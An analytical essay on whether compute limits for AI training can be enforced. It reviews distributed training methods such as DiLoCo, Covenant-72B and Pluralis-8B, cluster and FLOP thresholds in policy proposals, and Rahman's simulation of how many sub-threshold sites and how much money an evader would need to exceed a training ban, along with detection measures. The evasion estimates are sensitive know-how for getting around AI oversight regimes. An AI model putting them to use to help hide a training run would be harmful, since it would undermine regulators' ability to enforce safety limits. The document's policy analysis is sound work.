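Export controls can be useful even if foreign buyers get around them. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States benefits when adversaries have to obtain technology at greater cost and with more delay and uncertainty. By that standard, Huawei's extra chips and DeepSeek's extra engineering count as partial successes. A safety authority trying to prevent any training run above a fixed size would have less reason to be satisfied, because the forbidden run could still happen.

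But such an authority would have powers that the export officials lacked. The controls applied to sales abroad, so an American company could buy as many supercomputers or H100s as it could afford and join them in any way it liked. Neither episode therefore tested a law against large clusters at home. American officials also could not easily see what foreign buyers were doing. GAO reported in 2002 that China's government decided when US inspectors could visit, and that more than 700 checks on exported computers were outstanding. A domestic regulator could inspect a data centre without another government's permission and prosecute an owner who had hidden one.

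The October 2022 rules included one limit on whole systems. Exporters needed a licence for many items if they knew the items were for a Chinese supercomputer, which the rules defined as a system capable of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Between 1,500 and 3,000 H100s would reach that speed, depending on the number format, and a hall 20 metres square and three metres high has about that volume. If a buyer spread the same chips through several halls, the system could fall outside the definition, and the exporter might never find out.

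## How well many slow, linked machines can train an AI model

The clusters of the 1990s did well at work that divides into independent parts and badly at work whose parts depend on each other. AI training is in between, because the machines can do nearly all the arithmetic separately but have to keep combining their results. The clustering objection therefore holds only if they can do this over slow links without sitting idle most of the time. Researchers have made that much easier since 2023, mainly by having the machines combine their results less often.

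### Data-parallel training

The simplest way to divide the work is data-parallel training, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model. Each step goes like this:

1. Each machine takes a different batch of text from the training data.
2. It runs the text through its copy and calculates how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. This list of changes, the gradient, has one entry for every parameter.
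3. The machines send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Every machine makes the averaged changes to its copy, so the copies are identical again and the next step can begin.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings in this way, according to Epoch AI.

The method needs a lot of memory. A model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 144 gigabytes, while the best gaming cards have 24 to 32. Training also needs space for the gradient and for the running averages that most training methods keep for each parameter. A common total is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1.15 terabytes for this model. A machine that holds a full copy is therefore roughly a server with eight of the largest data-centre chips.

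The network is the other limit. Suppose each machine can send 100 megabytes per second and a training step takes 10 seconds. Sending 144 gigabytes takes 1,440 seconds, or 24 minutes. The share of time lost is:

time lost = sending time ÷ (sending time + computing time between exchanges)

| When the machines exchange | Computing time | Sending time | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 1,440 seconds | 99% |
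| After 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 1,440 seconds | 22% |
| After 500 steps, with the data compressed fifty-fold | 5,000 seconds | 29 seconds | 0.6% |

Exchanging data after every step is impractical, because the machines would work for ten seconds and then wait for 24 minutes. Exchanging rarely and compressing the data almost eliminates the delay. These figures assume a connection of 100 megabytes (800 megabits) per second, but Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the machines would lose 79 per cent of their time if they exchanged data every 500 steps, or 7 per cent if they also compressed it.

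This calculation is too simple in several ways. Averaging results among many machines usually takes about twice as much traffic as sending them once, and the slowest machine can hold up all the others. But good software can send data while the chips keep calculating, which avoids much of the delay. The calculation also assumes that every step is equally useful. If copies of the model train separately for 500 steps, they drift apart, and their average may be worse than what the machines would have produced by working together.

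### DiLoCo and its successors

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much harm the drift does. In their method, each worker trains its own copy of the shared model for many steps, then calculates how its copy has changed. The workers average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds. With eight workers, the method did as well as ordinary training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less.

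A worker can be several computers. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a follow-up to *DiLoCo*, describes the ideal arrangement as one copy of the model for each group of chips with fast links between them, with slow links only between the groups.

Adding copies does make training somewhat less efficient. From that study's results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tried anything close to 10,000 copies, so the sixfold figure is little more than a guess, but it suggests that a few large clusters would lose much less efficiency than thousands of small machines.

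DiLoCo also leaves the network idle for a long time and then sends the whole model at once. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues. A machine that stalls can also delay the exchange for all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* deals with this by accepting an approximate average, and its tests used models with up to about a billion parameters.

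Google DeepMind's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), tackles the same problem on a larger scale. A coordinator collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives the others a short grace period. A group that breaks down misses some updates and catches up when it returns. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Eight groups working this way spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training, compared with 58 per cent for an ordinary system that could drop its failed machines. In real training runs, the method matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

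*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation of eight data centres, the required bandwidth was 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. The average benchmark score was 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 for ordinary training.

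Nvidia trained a much larger model, with 340 billion parameters, in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The roughly 3,000 chips ran at more than 96 per cent of the speed they had reached at a single site. For a company that already owns data centres, distance is no longer much of an obstacle. But Google and Nvidia used data-centre chips with fast links inside each site, so both results are weak evidence of what a thousand home computers could do.

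### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the ordinary internet as of its publication in March 2026. The developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone with suitable equipment could take part and earn rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

Suitable equipment meant at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips that are each more than twice as fast as an H100. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 in any one round, and the average was 16.9. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have had 160 chips. Each round went like this:

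1. Every participant trained its copy for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
2. It calculated how far its parameters had moved and divided the list into blocks of 4,096 values. From each block it kept only the 64 largest movements.
3. It rounded each of these to two bits and added 12 bits to record its position in the block. It saved what it had left out and added most of that to the next round's movements.
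4. It uploaded the result to online storage.
5. A validator tested some of the updates to see whether they improved the model, and chose which to include. It marked participants down if their updates helped less on the text assigned to them than on other text, a sign that they might have copied someone else's work.
6. Everyone downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and started the next round from the same model.

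Compression reduces a block of 4,096 values at 32 bits each (131,072 bits) to 64 values at 14 bits each (896 bits), a 146-fold reduction. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, the figure was about 82 per cent.

Lidin and colleagues say they assumed connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these speeds do not fit the 70 seconds. A participant had to download up to 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second but 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. The figures are therefore probably in megabytes. If so, the participants had connections that very few homes have.

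The amount each machine must download also grows with the number of participants. If 3,200 machines took part in the same way, each would download more than 6 terabytes per round. Intermediate servers could average the updates before passing them on, but the method that worked for 20 powerful servers would need considerable redesign for thousands of small machines.

The finished model was about as good as two models that other developers had trained in conventional clusters, K2 and Meta's Llama 2:

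| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

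INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25, so Covenant-72B's score was a large improvement for training over the internet. The comparison with the other two models is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Covenant-72B may have benefited from better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the developers used different data and methods, so the scores cannot show exactly how much the slow connections lowered performance.

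At six operations per parameter per token, the run took:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about half the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the proposed international agreement would ban training. GPT-4 used an estimated 44 times as much compute, GPT-5 an estimated 140 times or so, and the largest runs of 2025 a thousand times. The run would have passed the proposed limit if it had lasted two and a half times as long or had two and a half times as many participants.

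Covenant-72B is therefore strong evidence that people can train a fairly large model over the internet, but weak evidence that they can do it on slow machines. Each B200's peak speed is more than 20 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cap in the earlier example, so the participants could not have used B200s under that cap. The run is more relevant to rules about cluster size, such as the registration threshold in Rahman's study.

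### Splitting the model across machines

If a machine can't hold the whole model, several must share one copy. Argonne National Laboratory's teaching slides, *pretraining llms* (2026), explain the main ways to do this. Tensor parallelism divides the tables of numbers inside each layer, so the machines must combine results within every layer. Argonne calls this "chatty" and advises keeping it inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few consecutive layers. The first machine processes some text and passes its intermediate results to the second, and so on to the last. The corrections then travel back from the last machine to the first.

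Only pipelines are practical over home connections, and even they need heavy compression. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using one to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Without compression, a machine would have had to pass on 5,120 numbers per token, or 42 megabytes for each 4,096-token passage at two bytes per number. Sending that takes 1.7 seconds at 200 megabits per second, the slowest connection allowed. A typical machine in the middle of the pipeline needed only about 0.28 seconds for its calculations, so the chips would have been waiting most of the time.

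The developers solved this by designing the model to represent the 5,120 numbers with about a hundredth as many. The typical wait was then 0.14 seconds, half as long as the calculations took.

Slow connections also matter less as models grow. If a developer doubles the width of each layer, the machines have twice as much data to send but four times as much arithmetic to do, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point about pipelines. It also describes an earlier project in which volunteers with consumer hardware did in 22 days what would have taken a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre chip, more than three months. But each volunteer had a copy of the whole model, which limited the model's size.

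Pluralis-8B is the best test so far of training on slower machines. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens. People contributed 330 machines, of which about 60 were connected at any one time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued even when many left at once. The system received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208.

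For each unit of peak speed, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a conventional H100 cluster. Its error on the training text stayed slightly above that of a reference run in one cluster. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison does not show how much compression reduced quality.

The contributors' machines were generally better equipped than home computers, and many were probably rented servers with gaming cards in them. Of the machines, 55 per cent had gaming cards, 22 per cent had the L40S, a data-centre chip, and the rest had expensive workstation cards. The median machine had a download speed of 703 megabits per second and 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while a home computer might have 16 or 32.

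Pluralis, the company behind the project, also did much of the computing itself. Its machines ran the first and last parts of the model, which supplied 30 per cent of the network's peak speed, and it kept four more machines in each of the five middle parts. These stable machines did the averaging, so that an unreliable contributor could not spoil everyone else's results.

The whole run took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth of the figure for Covenant-72B, but it gives a better idea of how many machines an evader would need. The network ran at about 24 per cent of its peak speed, compared with 40 per cent in the earlier example. At that rate, an evader would need about 5,300 machines at the cap, instead of 3,200, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If drift between copies made the job six times larger, as in Epoch AI's extrapolation, the evader would need about 32,000. At $2,000 each, the graphics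 cards would cost $64 million, which is a lot for a group of volunteers but not for a large company or a government.

This estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Pluralis ran about a hundred machines at once, and on average they were nearly four times as fast as the cap allows. A network of thousands would have more failures and more copies to keep in sync, and might need a different design. The estimate also assumes that the evader wants a model as good as 10²⁴ FLOP would normally produce. If the law defines the limit only in FLOP, the evader can exceed it with fewer machines but gets a worse model.

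### How far internet training could grow

In its December 2025 review, Epoch AI considered how much larger these runs could become. Ordinary data-parallel training of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion total parameters) would take about 5,000 years over a home connection of 60 megabits per second. But the developers of INTELLECT-1 had used only two of the available ways to reduce data transfer, exchanging data infrequently and rounding to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger. Larger models also need more training text, so the run could use about 64 times as much computation.

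Sending data during the calculations might allow the model's size to double again and the computation to quadruple. Together, these changes would take INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, not far below the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI doesn't expect every technique to work at that scale or in combination with the others. But heavy compression has since worked on a fairly large model, Covenant-72B, which was still in training when the review appeared.

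Finding enough chips is harder. The largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. That is a big assumption, because the early projects were tiny and growing from ten servers to two hundred is much easier than growing from ten thousand to two hundred thousand.

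The starting point may also have been lower than Epoch AI estimated. It put the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a 300th of what the largest data centres could achieve. But the developers' figures imply that an average round covered about 200 million tokens in 21 minutes, or 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. By that measure, the largest data centres were more than 4,000 times faster.

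Epoch AI used two cases to estimate how large internet training networks could become. Its figure for Folding@home's volunteers was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, which can't train AI models, but the same money would buy a data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years.

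Bitcoin mining is a less reliable guide than Folding@home to what home computers could do. Miners invest because the network pays them, and much of their equipment is in industrial buildings with cheap electricity. A training network that paid as well might attract similar investment, but the investors would probably buy data-centre chips and put them in warehouses too. A regulator could find those warehouses much more easily than gaming cards in people's homes.

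### Running finished models

Training a model is harder for a cluster than running a finished one, because copies of a finished model can answer questions without exchanging data with each other. A question and its answer may be a few kilobytes of text, while one uncompressed exchange in the training example is 144 gigabytes. If a model fits on one machine, a thousand such machines can run a thousand copies over almost any internet connection. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops.

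A per-machine cap would still limit how large a model each machine could run and how fast the model could answer, but not how many copies an owner could run. For example, an owner could have thousands of copies search for weaknesses in software by giving each one a different program to examine. The copies would lose very little time communicating over the network.

Larger models have to be split across machines, so network delay matters again. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model before the next can begin. If ten machines share a model and each handover takes 15 milliseconds, the network alone limits it to about seven tokens per second. BigScience's *Petals*, a system that splits models across volunteers' graphics cards, reaches up to six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is fast enough for a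 conversation but slow for long pieces of work. Newer software makes these arrangements easier to manage. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that decides whether to run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another machine or split the model among several.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, is making the difference between training and running models less clear because it includes a lot of both. Separate machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, so they do not have to wait for the latest version. According to Epoch AI, the developers of INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the parameters, so about 80 per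 cent of the work was of the kind that scattered machines do well.

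## Setting the limit on the cluster or the whole training run

If slow machines can train a model together, a regulator can limit the group instead of each machine. The law might cap the combined speed of a cluster, the total computation that goes into one model, or both. The cap on total computation is the one that keeps models small, but an inspector cannot tell from a room full of chips how much computation they have contributed to which model. Requiring owners to register large clusters gives inspectors something they can count. This works as long as clusters too small to register would take impractically long to reach the forbidden total.

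### Where four proposals draw the line

President Biden's 2023 executive order set thresholds for both training runs and clusters, although it only required reports. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it "the first living example of a compute threshold". Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report a cluster only if it exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, had fast links and was in a single data centre.

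Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* to ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or running an AI system at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The training total includes the computation used to prepare the training data, and if a small model learns from the output of a larger one, the larger one's training counts too. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several models. The limit on running speed is easier to get around because it counts only computation that could affect a particular answer, so the speeds of a thousand copies working independently are not added together.

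To enforce these limits, Aguirre would have manufacturers adapt their chips so that any cluster with fast links and a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority. The authority would also receive data on the cluster's use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would set the limit much lower. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book, suggests making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They accept that this would hold up a few interesting projects, but they see no point in looking for the largest safe number because they believe too high a limit would kill everyone. Because their rule limits ownership, an inspector would not have to work out which chips were connected. However,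 several owners with eight chips each could still pool them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025, would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

These limits differ greatly in size, but the relation between the two thresholds in each proposal matters most for evasion. The table shows how many clusters just under each limit an evader would need, assuming as before that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed and lose nothing to the network. Yudkowsky and Soares give no limit on total computation, so their row uses the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP from the MIRI agreement.

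| Proposal | Largest cluster it leaves alone | Threshold for one training run | Time one such cluster would need | Clusters needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 1 |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 320 |
| MIRI agreement | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 20 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP (borrowed) | 10 years | 40 |

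Under the executive order, a cluster just too small to report could have completed a reportable training run in a month, so officials would have relied on the developer to report the run. Aguirre's limits are the hardest to evade by splitting, because inspectors could hardly overlook 320 clusters of 1,000 H100s. But Aguirre would also allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI would, which is acceptable only if models of that size are safe.

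### The MIRI agreement

The agreement is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. It treats a set of AI chips as one cluster if any of these is true:

- the chips are in the same place;
- the servers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total; or
- the chips are networked to work on a job together.

The executive order required both a fast network and a single location, whereas here any one of these conditions is enough. Two groups of chips in different cities would count as one cluster if they trained a model together. Three standard H100 servers in one building would also count as a cluster, even if they did unrelated work, because they contain 24 chips.

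Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster faster than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private owners would still own their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but a small cluster might have to move into a larger facility, and its owner would then use it remotely.

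The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer provides the code, the data and an estimate of the total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
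| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of figures. The paper says it would be better to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take either. The paper compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

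MIRI therefore chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek's V3. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars. Since people already use larger models without catastrophe, the limit leaves a margin for better algorithms, though MIRI still describes it as a gamble. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that figure by accident. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to models already published. Governments can't recall those, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

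The figure of 16 H100s follows from the other two. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They get two years instead of the five in the table above because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at 50 per cent of the peak.

The figure does not follow from what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily locate clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that it probably isn't possible to monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

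### Twenty clusters of 16 chips

As the table shows, about 20 clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if network communication caused no delays. At MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips would cost about $10 million.

The agreement counts those 20 clusters as a single cluster of 320 chips because they are working on one job, but this rule is hard to enforce. An inspector who found one of them would see 16 chips, which anyone may own, and the owner could deny any connection with the others. MIRI acknowledges this problem. It had set the limit on links at 25 gigabits per second because that was faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, and developers considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training. Covenant-72B and similar projects have since shown that such training is possible over much slower links.

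### Rahman's simulator

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training a well-funded developer could do with sites below the registration threshold. The study, published in May 2026, sets difficult conditions for the developer. Each site has at most the speed of 16 H100s and a connection of 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second. The regulator uses satellite images, power and water records, internet traffic and inspections to look for illegal training.

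The developer has up to 740 days. Rahman gets this figure from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

At recent rates of progress, a developer whose training run would take longer than about four and a half months would do better to wait and start later with better equipment. Rahman assumes that the agreement would slow improvement to 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending, which extends this limit to about two years. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore gives evaders more time, because a model that takes two years to train is less out of date when it is finished.

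The simulator converts the computation the chips perform into the amount that a single cluster would need for the same result:

equivalent computation = computation performed × efficiency

Efficiency is the product of several factors. The long intervals between exchanges reduce it by 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing the updates reduces it by about 1 per cent. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data, which leaves 15 to 90 per cent of the value. If several sites share one copy, compressing the data that passes between them reduces efficiency further.

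Rahman then makes a second adjustment for quality. A small site can hold only a small model, so the developer trains it on far more text than is efficient. In the 10²⁶ FLOP case, the model gets 51 times as much text as the usual formula recommends. The last computation figure in each row below is how much computation one well-planned training run would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target, after network losses | Sites | Efficiency | Adjusted for quality | Hardware cost |
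|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek V3) | 7 | 60% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, estimate) | 101 | 26% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5, estimate) | 2,880 | 42% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
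| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Efficiency is higher again in the last two rows, where pairs of sites share each copy of the model and the copies exchange updates every 3 steps instead of every 18 or 19.

In the top row, two sites with 32 chips between them could break the agreement's main rule within two years, using hardware that costs less than many houses in San Francisco. The bottom rows are more reassuring, because between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP the cost rises more than a hundredfold while the quality-adjusted total only about triples.

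Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". That looks too strong, because even the $3.8 billion network's quality-adjusted total is only about a third of the GPT-5 estimate. Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh when the excess of text is moderate, since developers often overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run, but an excess of 51 times is not moderate.

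Rahman also notes that the configurations for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Those laws require safety tests or reports for large models but don't ban them. SB 53's penalties, at most $1 million, are too small to justify building thousands of secret sites. Rahman acknowledges that the extra cost is unattractive now and might be worth paying only under tighter rules.

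The results for large networks are also the least certain. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and extended them to up to 250 times more copies. More cautious assumptions about sharing a model between sites would halve the quality-adjusted total at 2,000 sites. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of good text and that every site finishes on time. But Covenant-72B did better than Rahman had first assumed, particularly in how far its developers could compress the updates. The two-site result needs little extrapolation, so it is probably the most reliable in the table.

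### Adding a memory limit

The agreement measures a cluster only by its speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can stay below the limit and still hold a large model. For example, 50 of Nvidia's A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but can have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. Rahman therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and MIRI has adopted the change.

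According to Rahman, this would reduce the largest model that one unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50 per cent more. In an earlier summary of the research, MIRI said the cost would nearly double. Few other people would notice the change, since an ordinary eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory and film studios' rendering computers mostly use a different kind.

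The loophole remains open at 10²⁴ FLOP, although MIRI says that the new definition closes it. The two sites in the top row of Rahman's table each have 16 H100s and exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they already comply with the definition. The memory limit does help in the middle rows, where the evader relied on chips with more memory.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what governments could do if the memory limit were not enough. They could lower the size at which owners must register, but inspectors would then have to find more clusters, including smaller ones, which would be more intrusive. They could also ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the agreement would also restrict research on distributed training. This restriction might slow further improvements, but the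 methods behind Rahman's results are already public.

### Finding an illegal network

Rahman rated the possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not measurements:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
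| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

A chip register works well because distributed training wastes computation, so an evader has to hide more chips than an honest developer would need. But older chips may be missing from the register, and newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so an evader could add unregistered chips to registered ones.

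Financial auditors look for the purchases. An order for $441 million of AI hardware would be hard to explain, even if it went through many small companies. For rented chips, Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look at how much data a group of chips sends and to which addresses, but the companies would need to share what they found.

Rewards for whistleblowers are cheap and need no new technology. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. A bill to do the same for illegal chip exports, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate. Somebody has to install and repair the machines at every site, so a network of 2,880 sites would involve many people who could claim a reward. Employees of a foreign government's secret project would be much harder to reach.

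The United States and Russia set a precedent for inspections with a treaty that began in 2011, under which they inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. With the newest training methods, training continues when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at once.

Most of these measures become more effective as the network grows. If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, as in the earlier example, inspectors would have a 2 per cent chance of finding a network of two sites, 29 per cent for 34 sites and 99.8 per cent for 625. MIRI was confident that an illegal network could not stay secret partly because it thought one would need tens of thousands of sites, far more than any network in Rahman's table.

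The agreement probably can't prevent a careful group from exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP, but the group would gain little. The agreement lets people keep using models from before it came into force, many of which were trained with more computation than that. An evader who wanted something better than those models would have to build a much larger network, with a much greater risk of discovery. This protection depends on the margin between 10²⁴ FLOP and the dangerous level, and better algorithms would reduce that margin.

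Mueller makes a more general criticism, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling all distributed computing, which is at best unrealistic. That would be true if any collection of computers were as useful as any other. But a network of 34 sites with data-centre chips depends on a product that very few companies make, and governments can track those chips without controlling every laptop. Mueller's argument is stronger against a limit so low that a group of home computers could reach it.

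These measures also have to succeed before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. If a model of that size were dangerous, anyone with a copy could run it on a cluster too small to register.

### The burden on small users

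Very few hobbyists own 16 H100s. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would mainly affect researchers and small companies. It could also apply to people who did not intend to combine their machines. If three research groups each kept an eight-chip server in the same building, their university would have an unregistered cluster. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight, a single owner could not buy a second server without monitoring.

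Gaming computers are a less obvious problem. MIRI says that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as fast as most consumer hardware, so between 48 and 160 home computers would equal 16 H100s. The agreement defines AI chips to include hardware that people can effectively adapt for AI, and it counts chips in the same place as a cluster whether or not they are connected. A large gaming café might therefore have to register. This is surely unintended, and the agreement leaves the exact list of chips to a later annex, which would need to exclude such places.

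Scher and colleagues do not think moving chips to a declared facility would be a great hardship for small owners, because many people already use rented chips remotely. That is reasonable for most research, but less so for a hospital that keeps its computers on site to protect patients' records, or for an engineer who needs to change the hardware.

One reader of the proposal argued online that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 chips would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest existing training runs, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. A cluster of that size would still need about 50 years to produce a leading model, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

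The reply on the authors' behalf was that most of the difference arose because they were trying to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that the calculation should use 8-bit numbers, which would halve the times. On those assumptions, a cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so the reply is sound if 10²⁴ is the right limit. The reader also considered only a single cluster, but Rahman's results show that an evader could combine several.

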